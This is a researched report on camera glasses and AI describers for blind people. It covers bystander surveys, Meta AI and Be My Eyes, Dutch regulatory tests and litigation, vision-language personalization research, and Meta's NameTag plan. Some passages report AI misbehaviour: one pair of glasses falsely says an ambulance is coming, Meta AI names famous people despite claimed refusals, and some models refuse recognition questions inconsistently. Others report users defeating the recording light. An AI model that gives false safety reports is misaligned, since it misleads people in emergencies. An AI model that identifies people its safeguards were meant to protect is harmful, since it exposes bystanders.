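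Learning more also made the corridor participants less comfortable with blind people wearing the device. Among online participants, the number uncomfortable with blind people using it rose from 38 to 50 out of 180, an increase that could be due to chance. Acceptance of assistive use seems more stable than acceptance of general use, but it can still change.

The office workers also distinguished between blind and sighted wearers, though less sharply, with average upset ratings of 2.1 for a blind co-worker and 2.5 for a sighted one. In the interviews, most said they would treat both alike, but only about half of the survey respondents had given identical scores. One interviewee worried about a sighted person picking up the blind person's device. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that employers could verify who has an impairment and give the extra information only to them. An employer could do this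 fairly easily, but a company that sells glasses to the public would have to ask blind customers for proof of disability or take their word for it.

A 2016 experiment by Halley Profita and colleagues, summarized by Lee and colleagues, had a similar result. Participants watched videos filmed from a bystander's position and were more positive about a wearable camera when they knew that its purpose was assistive. In Lee and colleagues' own videos, the wearer had a white cane or a guide dog, and survey respondents were told that the device was for blind people. Many people with low vision carry no cane, so a passerby who notices their glasses may not know the purpose and would then have no reason to be more lenient.

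People were also slightly more comfortable when the camera was easy to see. Half of the online respondents saw a blind person with a GoPro, a small action camera, strapped to the head, and the other half saw one wearing smart glasses. In the first group, 87 percent found the camera easy to notice, compared with 16 percent in the second. Those who saw the glasses were slightly more uncomfortable with recording and with pictures that the device used once without saving. However, many wearers would rather avoid conspicuous hardware. One blind participant refused to wear bulkier glasses because they would attract unwanted attention.

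All of these studies predate the AI assistants now built into mass-market glasses. People may have grown used to such glasses, or the dispute over NameTag may have made them more suspicious. The result about hidden cameras seems especially relevant today, since most such glasses now look ordinary. The percentages are a less reliable guide to current opinion, partly because the samples were unusual. The office workers were mostly aged 25 to 30 and worked with technology, and the sighted people in the corridor had an average age of 25.

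Online recruitment can bring in automated or careless responses. When Akter and colleagues tested their survey on Mechanical Turk, they judged 211 of 318 responses to be the work of automated programs, and they tightened their checks before the main study. Lee and colleagues had used the same website, with two questions to catch careless respondents. Their corridor participants, who could not have been automated programs, showed the same drop in approval for general use, which makes the online result more believable.

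### Agreeing in a survey and agreeing to be enrolled

The figure of more than 85 percent doesn't justify letting users save any friend's face without asking, because up to 15 percent didn't agree. Among 50 friends, that could be seven people, and a wearer would have to ask everyone to find out who they are.

The question also didn't cover everything enrollment involves. Respondents said whether they would be okay with the camera recognizing them by name when they knew the wearer, but the question didn't mention a saved faceprint or how long the device would keep one. The corridor study suggests that storage matters to people. Sighted participants rated the acceptability of one-time use of their picture at 2.6, but rated recording to improve the system at 1.0. A saved faceprint is neither of these, so the survey doesn't show what people would think of it. In their 2021 paper, Lee and colleagues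 expected that concerns might grow if glasses had to store data about acquaintances, even on the device.

The corridor experiment also shows that people may understand little of what they consent to. The sighted participants had agreed to a camera recording that they knew might include their faces, but the researchers hadn't told them about the camera in the glasses or what its software would extract. Some changed their answers once they knew. The researchers had good reason to withhold this information, since they wanted people to behave naturally.

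Answers to hypothetical questions may also be too generous. Ahmed and colleagues warn that people might give socially acceptable answers, and few would want to seem unhelpful to a blind colleague. Akter and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by telling respondents that some people were comfortable with such devices and others were not. They tested three versions of the wording and found no significant difference in the answers. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that people would act as they answered if a real colleague asked to store their face.

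Surveys are more useful for deciding what a device should ask permission for. The office workers mostly thought that a device needed no permission to report what any sighted person in the room could see, but that it should tell people it was doing so. They wanted to give consent, and be able to withdraw it, for facts from a database or a profile. Recognizing a saved face falls between the two cases but is closer to the second, because the name comes from a stored record.

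Some interviewees also wanted the device to report only what a sighted person could see from the same place. One objected to a blind boss getting reports about people sitting behind him. Akter and colleagues tested this by describing glasses with only a front camera to half of their respondents and glasses with front and rear cameras to the rest. Sighted respondents were somewhat less comfortable with the rear camera, mainly when it would reveal whether they were looking at the wearer. Visually impaired respondents were about equally comfortable with both designs. Several argued that a sighted person could get the same information with a "simple turn of the head." They have a point, but other people can see a head turn, and the interviewees valued that signal.

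### Blind people's own privacy

Some of the blind people whom Akter and colleagues surveyed considered it impolite to be told a person's weight, or didn't want to know about ethnicity in case it made them judge people. Others worried about how they would look to people around them, including one who "would feel like a robot." Twenty-four of the 128 respondents raised concerns about accuracy, and several of these feared embarrassing themselves by acting on a wrong guess. This happened to one woman in the corridor, who said "excuse me, sir" to a woman after the glasses identified her as a man.

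Wearers also risk exposing things they can't see. Ahmed and colleagues point out that blind people can't look through their pictures to check what the camera captured, so they are less likely to notice if malicious software is photographing their private life. According to Akter and colleagues, an earlier survey found that visually impaired people who sent pictures to human helpers worried more about bystanders in the pictures than about themselves. Companies shouldn't treat this concern for others as permission to keep the wearer's pictures.

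Blind people are also bystanders. Ahmed and colleagues surveyed only sighted people because they assumed blind people would be more willing to help a blind wearer, and they called for others to test this assumption. Even if it is right, it wouldn't apply when the wearer is sighted. Errors about appearance affect blind people too. One visually impaired 21-year-old reported that AI had guessed their age as anywhere from 16 to 45.

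A totally blind person can't see a camera, a recording light or the green flash on PeopleLens. The shutter sounds MyEye makes during enrollment could alert them, but ordinary scanning would need its own sound.

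## Be My Eyes and Meta AI on Ray-Ban Meta glasses

The sighted people in those experiments judged prototypes, but today a bystander is more likely to meet a blind person wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses. These look like ordinary glasses but contain a camera, microphones and speakers. Meta makes them with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica and sells them to the general public. The glasses don't recognize saved faces, because Meta has not released NameTag. A blind wearer can still ask Meta AI aloud about what the camera sees, or use Be My Eyes to have a sighted volunteer describe it.

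### From a question to an answer

To use Meta AI, the wearer says "Hey Meta" and asks a question. In a demonstration for CBS News' *AI-powered glasses help blind people run races, navigate cities and gain independence*, the wearer asked, "Hey Meta, what's in front of me?" and the glasses quickly identified a photographer and his camera.

The microphones pick up the wearer's question and the camera takes a picture. Kulche (2026) explains in *Camerabril stuurt ongefilterde foto's naar Meta* that the wearer needs a nearby phone running the Meta AI app, so the picture presumably travels through the phone. A model on Meta's servers analyzes the picture, and the wearer hears the answer from speakers near the ears. Meta says the glasses cover any faces in the picture before sending it. The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond, where Kulche works, disputes this.

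Be My Eyes is a Danish app that started in 2015 and has roughly ten million volunteers and a million blind or low-vision users. On a phone, the user points the camera at something and the app picks a random volunteer who speaks the same language and is in the same time zone. The volunteer watches live video and talks to the user. The app has also had an AI describer since 2023, but it mainly adds human volunteers to Meta's glasses. Since 2024, wearers have been able to start a call by voice and let the volunteer see through the glasses' camera.

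A Be My Eyes volunteer sees continuous video, while Meta AI answers from a picture taken when the wearer asks a question. The volunteer can therefore ask the wearer to turn around or step closer, and can mention things the wearer didn't think to ask about, such as a woman waving.

### What a describer can say about a friend

If the blind guest at the party asks Meta AI about the man by the window, it might say that the man has short black hair and a moustache. The Firewall, a Dutch group that is suing Meta, got descriptions like this when it tested the glasses for *Meta-bril herkent gezichten, ondanks wat Meta de rechter vertelt* (The Firewall, 2026). The assistant also described someone in a photo as happy because the corners of the mouth curled upward.

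A volunteer can also describe the man, and can use what the guest already knows. If the guest says that his friend Anna is tall and planned to wear a green jacket, the volunteer can look for someone like that and guide him across the room. But a volunteer picked at random has never seen Anna, so neither of them will be sure it's her until she speaks. The guest's sister could name her at once from the same video. People don't usually wear name badges to a friend's party, but at a conference Meta AI or a volunteer could probably read one out.

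Meta AI has no saved picture of Anna to compare with the person in view. Meta's lawyers also told an Amsterdam court in November 2026 that the company had designed the assistant not to describe facial features or identify people when asked. The Firewall's test contradicts both claims. When testers looked at photos through the glasses and asked who they were seeing, the assistant named Donald Trump, Tim Cook, Mark Rutte and Mark Zuckerberg, among others.

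The Firewall has an interest in the result. It tested photos of famous people, whose faces a model could have learned from thousands of published pictures, so the test doesn't show that Meta AI would name a private person. It does suggest that Meta's refusal to identify people has gaps, but these are of little use to a blind guest whose friends aren't famous.

### Why blind people took up the glasses

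Price is an obvious reason for a blind buyer to choose Meta's glasses over OrCam's MyEye Pro. *Meta Is Flooding the Market With Smartglasses*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, lists Meta's cheapest glasses at $299, Ray-Bans at $379 and an Oakley sports model at $499. The MyEye Pro, at £3,700, costs more than ten times as much as the Ray-Bans. Price doesn't explain choosing Meta over Envision, whose Ally Solos had an early price of $399.

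Like the specialist wearables, the glasses leave both hands free. Michael Cush, who was born legally blind and trains other blind people at the organization Visions, told CBS News that he uses smart glasses together with Be My Eyes and Seeing AI to find building numbers and read signs. He stressed that they add to a cane or guide dog but can't replace either.

Thomas Panek, the blind head of Lighthouse Guild, ran the New York City Half Marathon guided mainly by Meta's glasses, with a safety runner nearby. The glasses announced turns and water stops. He was most moved by hearing them describe the spectators and their shirts. Meta had customized the glasses for the race, and Panek is helping the company develop accessibility tools, so his run is better evidence of what the technology can do with expert help than of what a buyer can expect.

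Meta also donated more than 100,000 pairs to blind veterans over President Trump's birthday weekend in June 2026. OrCam claims only "tens of thousands" of users worldwide, so this donation may have given wearable cameras to more blind people than OrCam has in its whole history. How many of the veterans wear the glasses regularly may depend on training. Panek has started a program that gives blind veterans both the glasses and training.

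### What the Dutch regulator found in six models

A blind wearer also needs accurate descriptions. In November 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published tests of six AI camera glasses. According to Biometric Update's *Dutch tests find smart glasses privacy safeguards fail in practice*, the glasses ranged in price from under €100 to over €500, and the authority tested two of them in simulated emergencies and other safety situations. The authority didn't name the models, so nobody can attribute the results to Meta.

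When a tester asked for help with a resuscitation, one pair of glasses repeatedly responded that an ambulance was on its way, although no one had called one. The glasses also made mistakes with medicine information and extreme weather warnings. A blind wearer who can't check the medicine leaflet could call a Be My Eyes volunteer for a second opinion.

The authority's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said that the glasses were not currently suitable for anyone, including people with low vision, because the safety risks were too great (Metronieuws' *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens test 6 AI-brillen*, 2026). She advised manufacturers to work with organizations that understand low vision to fix them. The authority's own statement was somewhat milder, advising consumers not to buy the glasses for general use but acknowledging that they could be valuable to people with low vision (reported in Blik op Nieuws'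 *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af*).

Several models had security flaws that could let someone nearby connect without permission, watch recordings or operate the camera. On nearly all of them, the recording light was hard to see and easy to cover. Most kept filming with the light covered, even though their manufacturers had said this was impossible.

### The recording light on Meta's glasses

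Meta's glasses have a white light on the front that blinks when the wearer takes a photo or starts a video. If something blocks the light, the camera should stop working. Consumentenbond's *Camerabril gevaar voor de privacy* (2026) reports that people can't always see the light in sunshine or from a distance, but the camera can still take sharp pictures of them from that distance.

Some users have disabled the light or found ways around it. *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* (Kimery, 2026) described new measures against tampering in July, and Meta announced another software update in late August. Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, said only a small number of people had tried to get around the light (Business Today's *Meta blocks hidden filming on AI glasses amid safety scrutiny*). According to РБК-Україна's *Приватність на першому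 місці*, a Ukrainian news report on Meta's 2026 developer conference, sensors now check the light continuously, and breaking or removing it disables the camera.

Consumentenbond could still film with the light covered after Meta's updates of 2 September, so the protection remained incomplete. Bystanders cannot tell who has tampered with their glasses, even if Himel is right that few people do.

Even an intact recording light stays off when the wearer asks Meta AI about the scene. Kimery (2026) drew attention to this in September in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera without recording light*. Meta says this is because the camera takes the picture to answer a question and doesn't save it to the wearer's photo collection.

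This affects blind wearers more than others, because they use the camera mainly to get descriptions of their surroundings. A blind man could ask about the people around him all evening without the light coming on. He might prefer that, but the people he asks about would have no sign that he was using the camera.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a stricter view in October, saying that a light should alert people to image capture even when the images are only for an AI assistant. This seems right for bystanders, because Meta AI can't answer a question about a scene without sending a picture to Meta, while a holiday photo may never leave the wearer's own collection.

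Meta is also exploring a feature that would capture sound and images constantly without turning on the light. People familiar with the project told the Wall Street Journal that Meta would not store the data or give the wearer a library of recordings. A bystander could be in the camera's view for a whole dinner without a light to show that it was on.

### Faces sent to Meta's servers

Meta has described a safeguard that would make the missing light less serious. The company says that when the wearer asks a question, software on the device finds the faces in the picture and permanently replaces their pixels with a plain oval or rectangle before sending the picture to Meta's servers. This would require face detection but no faceprints, and Meta would still be able to describe the party without receiving anyone's face.

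Meta repeated this account at the hearing in Amsterdam on 26 November 2026. On 1 December, Kulche reported that a technical investigation Consumentenbond had submitted as evidence showed perfectly sharp faces reaching Meta's servers. The investigators found no sign that the glasses covered any faces. Kulche's article doesn't give the number of pictures or explain how the investigators examined them, and Consumentenbond is a party to the case, so independent replication would be valuable.

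The Firewall's test supports the same conclusion. After Meta AI had named famous people in photos viewed through the glasses, the testers covered the faces with gray ovals and shared the edited photos with the assistant. It could no longer identify the people, which suggests that their faces had been visible to it the first time. The glasses may be worse at detecting faces in photos than on real people, which would make this test weaker evidence on its own, but that wouldn't explain what Consumentenbond found in pictures from the glasses.

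The assistant described a man's moustache and the corners of his mouth, which an oval over his face would have hidden. This is another reason to doubt Meta's account. Meta's safeguard would also keep such details from blind wearers. In the corridor study by Lee and colleagues, blind participants particularly wanted to know whether a person was looking at them, which is hard to judge when the eyes are covered. The glasses could work out where a person is looking before covering the face and send only that result, but this would need more processing on the device.

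РБК-Україна reports that Meta used to store pictures from AI questions on its servers, where outside contractors could view and label them to train AI models. In September 2026 Meta introduced an opt-out. If the wearer turns it on, Meta uses a picture only to answer the question and then deletes it immediately. The wearer makes this choice, although the people in the picture may have more to lose if Meta stores it.

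Meta disputes that it processes data unlawfully, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*. Whatever the court decides, the finding undermines the idea that a describer protects bystanders simply because it doesn't name them. If Consumentenbond is right, when a blind wearer asks Meta AI about the room, the faces of everyone nearby may be sent to a large company without a light to warn them. A device that matches faces locally, as MyEye seems to, would send none of those pictures.

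A Be My Eyes call also shows bystanders' faces to a volunteer they haven't agreed to be seen by. Covering the faces isn't a realistic safeguard, because the volunteer needs to see them to be much help. The volunteer is one person rather than a company with millions of such pictures, but bystanders have no more say in the call than they do when a wearer asks Meta AI a question.

### The Amsterdam lawsuit

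Consumentenbond had first demanded that Meta stop selling the glasses in the Netherlands and change them to comply with privacy law. Himel answered that sales would continue and compared the criticism to the uproar over the first camera phones (Cybernews' *Dutch group sues Meta after it refuses to alter its "spy glasses"*). Consumentenbond announced its lawsuit on 15 October 2026, joining The Firewall and Offlimits, which campaigns against online sexual abuse.

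Consumentenbond wants Meta to change the glasses and their default settings within two weeks of a ruling in its favor, and to stop processing data unlawfully for AI. If Meta can't make the glasses comply, the association wants their sale banned. The claimants have asked for penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €100 million, according to Krone's *Smarten Brillen von Meta droht Verkaufsstopp*.

Meta's lawyer, Bastiaan Kemp, argued that a manufacturer can't be responsible for every case of deliberate misuse, and that the demands would harm legitimate users and amount to a product recall. He also denied that Meta trains AI on pictures taken with the glasses in Europe. The argument about misuse is a reasonable reply to complaints about wearers who film strangers in changing rooms, but it doesn't address the complaint about faces on Meta's servers, because those pictures come from people who use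 the assistant as Meta intended.

The court expects to rule by 24 December 2026, but had not ruled by the start of the month. A ban would apply only in the Netherlands, but blind people there could lose a cheap and useful device because of a dispute that is mostly about sighted users. Consumentenbond has therefore asked for an exception for medical need (de Witte, 2026, in *Consumentenbond start rechtszaak tegen Meta om camerabril*). The Dutch regulator, which hasn't ruled out seeking a ban itself, also said that any ban would have to take blind and low-vision users into account (Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen*).

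An exception would greatly reduce the number of cameras on the street, and the surveys of bystanders suggest that people would accept the remaining ones more readily. The exception alone wouldn't change where the pictures go. Consumentenbond says Meta would still have to protect the privacy of blind wearers and the people around them, which would probably mean making the promised face covering work.

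## Teaching a vision-language assistant to know particular people

Meta AI can describe a woman by the window to a blind guest, but it can't tell him that she is his friend Anna. It is a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and such models mostly learn general categories. *ReCoG* (2026), a paper on adapting them to individual users, gives the example of a model that can recognize a dog but not the user's own dog.

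Developers can enable a vision-language assistant to recognize a particular person, such as Anna, in three ways. A separate face matcher can recognize her and pass her name to the model. Engineers can train a small addition to the model that represents her. Or the user can send labeled photos of her with each question. At present, the separate matcher works best for recognizing a group of friends, mainly because the language model doesn't have to compare faces.

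### A face matcher that passes names to the describer

Suppose the guest takes a picture of the room with his glasses. Anna, whom he has enrolled, is by the window, and two men he has never met are talking beside a table. Software on his phone finds three faces, computes a faceprint for each and compares them with his gallery. The scores here are invented, and the threshold is 0.50.

| Face in the picture | Closest person in the gallery | Score | What the phone passes on |
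|---|---|---|---|
| Woman on the left | Anna | 0.72 | "Anna" and the position of her face |
| Man in the center | A cousin | 0.31 | No name |
| Man on the right | A colleague | 0.18 | No name |

The phone sends the describer the picture and a short text. The text identifies the face 150 to 230 pixels from the left edge as Anna's and instructs the describer to use no other names. The describer returns "Anna is by the window in a green jacket. Two men are talking beside a table," and the phone reads this aloud. If the matcher had not recognized Anna, the guest would have heard "a woman is by the window".

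The describer can still give Anna's name to the wrong person if it misjudges where her face is. AWS's *Image understanding limitations*, a guide to Amazon's Nova models, warns that they may perform poorly on tasks that require locating things precisely. A developer could reduce this risk by having the phone draw a letter next to Anna's face in the image instead of sending coordinates.

With the letter, the phone could also call her "person A", cover all three faces, and put "Anna" back into the answer before reading it aloud. The company that runs the describer would then receive neither her name nor anyone's face. The guest would lose details such as expressions, as with the face covering that Meta promised.

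Two research systems from 2026 divide the work roughly this way, but neither covers the faces in its pictures. *Beyond Reactive Assistance* (2026) describes a wearable system for people with mild cognitive impairment, who typically need help with only a few dozen familiar faces. A phone matches the faces, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision describes the scene in the cloud. The paper says the local matching gives "strong privacy protection". This is fair for the saved faces, but the camera pictures, including any strangers in them, still go to the cloud.

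*VisionAId* (Florea and Spînu, 2026) presents an Android app for blind people. Its face detector and faceprint network together take up about 14 megabytes and work offline. When the user asks for a description, the app sends a camera frame to Google's Gemini and speaks the answer within one to three seconds. Naming and describing appear to be separate functions, so the user may have to work out that "Anna" and "a woman by the window" are the same person. If something stays very close in front of the phone for 1.5 seconds, the app also sends a frame automatically to get advice about the obstacle. Someone who stopped to chat could presumably trigger this.

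### MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA: a small addition for each person

A vision-language model turns a picture into lists of numbers, which its language part processes together with the user's question. In 2024, two research groups showed that engineers could add a few more lists to represent a particular person or object and leave nearly all of the original model unchanged.

Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues, in *MyVLM*, still use an ordinary face matcher to decide whether Anna is in the picture. If she is, the software adds a learned list of numbers, e, which leads the model to work her name into its answer. To find e, the researchers took four photos of each person, wrote a caption containing the person's name for each photo, and solved

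e* = argmin Σ L(tᵢ, o(Iᵢ, e))

Here Iᵢ is a photo, tᵢ is the caption they wrote for it, o(Iᵢ, e) is the caption the model produces, and L is a penalty that grows the more the two captions differ. The computer adjusts e to minimize the total penalty.

In tests on 16 people, captions included the right name 97 percent of the time with one underlying model and 80 percent with another. Alaluf and colleagues report in their supplement that the face matcher alone identified the right person in 96.4 percent of pictures, named another enrolled person in 2.3 percent and found no match in 1.3 percent. Every picture showed someone enrolled, so these figures don't measure how often the system would mistake a stranger for an enrolled person.

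Some captions also included details that a picture can't show. The original model described one scene as a couple at a table, while the personalized version described the enrolled woman on a bench with "her husband". The captions written for training may have taught the model to guess at relationships. A blind guest could hear his friend named correctly but be told, wrongly, that the man beside her is her husband.

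Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2024) did not use the separate matcher in *Yo'LLaVA*. They used five photos of a person to train 16 lists of numbers that replace a written description, plus a label that the model can use as a name. They also trained on about 200 pictures without the person, because a model trained only on pictures of Anna can learn to answer yes every time. About half of these were look-alikes, which raised accuracy from 75 to 91 percent in one comparison.

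The look-alikes came from LAION, a large collection of images from the web. Engineers may therefore use a hundred pictures of people who resemble a friend, without those people's consent, to teach the model to recognize the one friend who has agreed.

The researchers tested the model on 40 subjects, ten of them people. It correctly answered yes for 94.9 percent of pictures that contained the subject, and no for 89.8 percent of those that didn't. That means it gave a false yes for about one in ten pictures without the subject, which is far too many for a blind user. If the software checked each picture for 50 friends at that rate, it would produce about five false names per picture. The rate for strangers could be higher, since most of the other subjects in the test were pets, landmarks, objects or fictional characters, which are easy to tell apart from Anna.

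According to *Personalization Toolkit* (2025), both methods work only if the question contains the saved name. The guest could ask "Is Anna here?" but not "Who is here?", the question he wants answered when he walks in. The paper promotes a rival method, but its criticism is consistent with how both groups trained their models, using questions and instructions that named the subject.

### Successors that need less training

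Many newer methods avoid training an addition for every friend. *Personalization Toolkit* detects the saved subject and then has the model write a caption, so it goes back to using a separate matcher. *Training-Free Personalization via Retrieval and Reasoning on Fingerprints* (2025) needs only one picture, a name and a category for each entry in the user's database. In *Ego* (2026), Seifi, Gardier and colleagues save the parts of the model's internal picture data that mostly represent the subject, and give them back to the model later as a memory. They report strong gains in tests with one subject, several subjects and video.

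Other researchers still train the model but prepare it for groups. *MC-LLaVA* (2025) combines the additions for several subjects and estimates where each one is in the picture. *Personalize Your Large Vision-language Models With In-context Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses one to six reference pictures per subject and trains on scenes with up to five subjects. Only 5 percent of its training cases contain none of the subjects, so a model trained on this mix might too often mistake a stranger on the street for a friend.

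The usual scores wouldn't necessarily reveal such a problem. *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares five earlier methods and lists "name recall" as the measure for four, including MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA. Alaluf and colleagues calculated it as the share of captions that contain the right name, using only pictures in which the subject is present, so a model that called every woman "Anna" would score very well on pictures of Anna. Developers of assistive glasses would also need to count how often the model names someone who isn't in the gallery.

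### Reference photos in the prompt

With this method, the user sends a few photos labeled "Anna", then the picture of the party, and asks whether she is there. The assistant needs no additional training, and any assistant that accepts several pictures at once could in principle do this.

*MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 111 people, animals, objects and characters, replacing the subjects' names with a neutral label so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of them. Six open models answered 71.5 percent of the recognition questions correctly with one reference photo, 73.3 percent with five, and 77.1 percent with a one-sentence written description instead of photos. Photos worked better than descriptions for telling apart two animals of the same species, which is closer to telling Anna from the other women at a party. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025,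 so current ones probably score higher.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried reference photos with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. With five photos, it wrongly reported the subject in only 0.2 percent of pictures without it, far fewer than Yo'LLaVA, but missed the subject in 15 percent of pictures that contained it. Even that low false rate would produce a wrong name in about one picture out of ten if the model had to check each picture for 50 friends.

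A model may also answer from the description rather than from the face. *Training-Free VLM Personalization via Calibrated Residual Decoding* (2026) warns that prompting with a user's profile can mix real evidence with the model's general expectations. If Anna's profile mentions a green jacket, for example, the model might identify any woman in green as Anna. The paper's method runs the model again with an empty profile and an altered one, then gives more weight to what only the real profile changes. This improved results but requires more computation for each answer.

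Researchers are still testing how well general models compare faces. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) has four of them rate 200,000 pairs of face pictures from 0 to 1 and give reasons. In one example, a model gives a score of 0.55 and cites an oval face and high cheekbones. A blind user couldn't check that reason, which would also fit many strangers.

Sending photos every time also uses many tokens, the units in which a model processes its input. One photo took up about 1,000 tokens in the GPT-4V test, so five photos of each of fifty friends would add about 250,000 tokens to every question.

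Kim and colleagues found that every closed model they tested except Google's Gemini evaded some questions, including as many as 2,237 of the 7,501 about people. Most of the people were film characters, and these models may have been especially likely to avoid naming actors.

The refusals weren't consistent either. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-4V had a written description of a woman and declined to say whether she was in a photo. It did confirm that she was there when the question was about her and her dog together, so refusals like this don't reliably protect anyone.

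### False names, deletion, servers and refusals

| | Separate matcher | Learned addition | Photos in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| False names | Developer can measure them and adjust a threshold | One in ten pictures without the subject (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.2% of such pictures with five photos (same test) |
| Deleting Anna | Delete her faceprint and photos | Delete her learned numbers and photos | Stop sending her photos; the provider may have kept copies |
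| Sent to a server | Picture of the scene, with faces covered if the developer chooses | Picture of the scene and training photos, unless the model runs locally | Picture of the scene and friends' photos with every question |
| Refusing to name others | Describer can keep its blanket refusal | Needs an exception for saved people | Needs an exception for saved people |

A learned addition is easy to delete if each person has a separate one. Kim and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning, which changes how the model processes its input, than from additions like Yo'LLaVA's. But if a developer fine-tuned one model on all 50 friends, removing Anna would probably require retraining it without her.

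The last row of the table matters most for bystanders. With a separate matcher, a company can leave its refusal rule unchanged, because the describer gets Anna's name as text and never has to identify a face. If the describer still refuses to attach a name to a person in a picture, the phone can insert it afterward. The other methods require the company to let the model recognize some faces and rely on it to refuse for all others.

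### Why a labeled photo can't show consent

Kim and colleagues write a personalized answer as y = f(x, t, p), where x is the new picture, t is the question, and p is what the user has supplied about a person. Suppose Anna sends the guest a portrait so he can save her face. A man who has been following her downloads the same portrait from her public profile and also labels it "Anna". Both users have supplied the same p, so if they ask the same question about the same picture, the model has no basis for answering them differently.

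Better training can't solve this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two men. Typing that Anna agreed doesn't help, since either man could do it. A separate matcher that accepts stored photos has the same weakness, so any check for consent has to happen when the face is saved.

Alaluf and colleagues obtained written consent from everyone in their pictures and planned to publish only the photos of objects, though their software would have worked just as well on people who had not consented.

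### What published policies allow in 2026

Anthropic tells developers that its Claude models cannot be used to name people in images and will refuse to do so. AWS gives the same rule for Nova and extends it to documents and videos. Neither company mentions an exception for people who have agreed to be named, or says whether a model describing an image may repeat a name supplied by a separate face-recognition system.

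OpenAI prohibits the use of its services for "facial recognition databases without data subject consent", which seems to allow a gallery of friends who have agreed. It also prohibits "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", which could rule out glasses that name those friends on a street. A model may refuse even when the policy allows a use. OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the models that avoided questions in tests by Kim and colleagues.

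Among the products covered so far, Seeing AI comes closest to the party example, because it can include saved people's names in its detailed photo descriptions. Envision also recognizes saved faces, but its instructions describe this as a separate function. Meta AI has no gallery. MyVLM, Yo'LLaVA, their successors and the system for people with cognitive impairment are research. VisionAId is also research, but Florea and Spînu have published its source code, which a developer could adapt to pass names to the describer.

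## Meta's NameTag: the plan, the code and the dispute

Meta AI has no gallery of saved faces, but Meta has developed software, internally called NameTag, that would give its glasses one. It would compare faces in front of the camera with faceprints on the wearer's phone and notify the wearer of a match. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, says blind people ask the company for this more than anything else. More than 70 organizations want Meta to abandon NameTag, mainly because they fear that wearers would use it to identify strangers. Biometric Update still described the feature as unreleased in early December 2026.

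### A launch planned for a conference for the blind

The New York Times revealed the plan on 13 February 2026. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*, a summary of the newspaper's report, Meta had been discussing the feature since early 2025. In a document from May 2025, staff planned to offer it to people at a conference for the blind before the general public, but the conference launch never happened.

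The staff had also considered timing, and expected to launch in a "dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups most likely to attack Meta would be busy with other concerns. Nearly every later account of NameTag repeats this line, and critics treat it as proof that Meta knew how people would react.

Meta had not decided whom the glasses should recognize. One option was people the wearer already knew through a Meta service, which would presumably include Facebook friends. Another was people the wearer might not know who had a public account on a service such as Instagram. Wearers would not be able to look up just anyone. The friends option would tell a blind guest at a party most of what he wants to know. The public accounts option could also give any wearer on a train the name of a passenger who has a public Instagram account.

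Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly wanted the feature because it would distinguish the glasses from competing products and make the AI assistant more useful. Both are reasons to sell it to everyone, not only to blind people. Meta told the newspaper that it often heard about interest in such a feature, that some products already had it, and that it was "still thinking through options". The company had considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses, released in 2021, but left it out because of technical problems and ethical concerns. It shut down Facebook's face recognition the same year.

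### The letters of March and April

Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, wrote to Zuckerberg on 17 March. They conceded that face recognition "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users", but said Meta's privacy record raised serious questions about its plan, according to Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses*. They argued that nobody consents to biometric data collection just by walking down a street or entering a café.

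Computer Weekly's *US lawmakers quiz Meta over ‘dangerous’ facial recognition plans for smart glasses* includes two questions from the senators that are central to how a gallery of friends would work. They asked whether users could upload pictures of friends, relatives and coworkers to create a personal database, and whether people in view of the glasses, as well as owners, could have their biometric data deleted. The senators wanted answers by 6 April.

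On 31 March, 64 organizations sent a joint letter to Meta, its partner EssilorLuxottica, the White House, regulators and members of Congress. The Consumer Federation of America organized the letter, according to EPIC (2026), which signed it. The groups pointed to harm that the glasses already cause without face recognition. Biometric Update's *Meta’s facial recognition smart glasses plan sees increasing opposition* describes two of their examples. Subcontractors in Kenya had labeled videos from the glasses that showed bathroom visits, sex and bank details, and users had disabled the recording light to film women secretly. The groups argued that such recordings would be much more dangerous if software could also name the people in them.

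A longer letter followed on 13 April with 75 signatories, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the digital rights group EFF. In ACLU of Massachusetts' *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026), the groups demand that Meta release no face recognition on any wearable device and disclose any talks with immigration agencies about the glasses. They reject opt-outs, design changes and "incremental safeguards", and say there is no way to get meaningful consent from everyone affected.

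The groups also distrust Meta itself. Biometric data lawsuits in Illinois and Texas had already cost the company roughly $2 billion. Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties* adds that when Meta reorganized its privacy reviews, it laid off more than 100 employees and replaced most manual reviews with automated systems. Meta had set up those reviews after the FTC's $5 billion penalty.

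The April letter names many groups at special risk, including survivors of domestic violence, immigrants, religious minorities, and gay and transgender people. It doesn't mention blind or disabled people, either as people who might benefit or as people the glasses might harm, and no organization of blind people signed it. The senators had mentioned the benefit to blind users in one sentence. The omission doesn't make the coalition's argument wrong, but it means the letter doesn't answer Meta's best argument, that the glasses could help blind people.

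### The code in the Meta AI app

On 4 June, WIRED reported that much of NameTag was already on people's phones. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) describes the findings. The code was in the Meta AI app, which people have downloaded more than 50 million times. Meta had added the main components as early as January. They were switched off, but by May the app also contained text that called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met".

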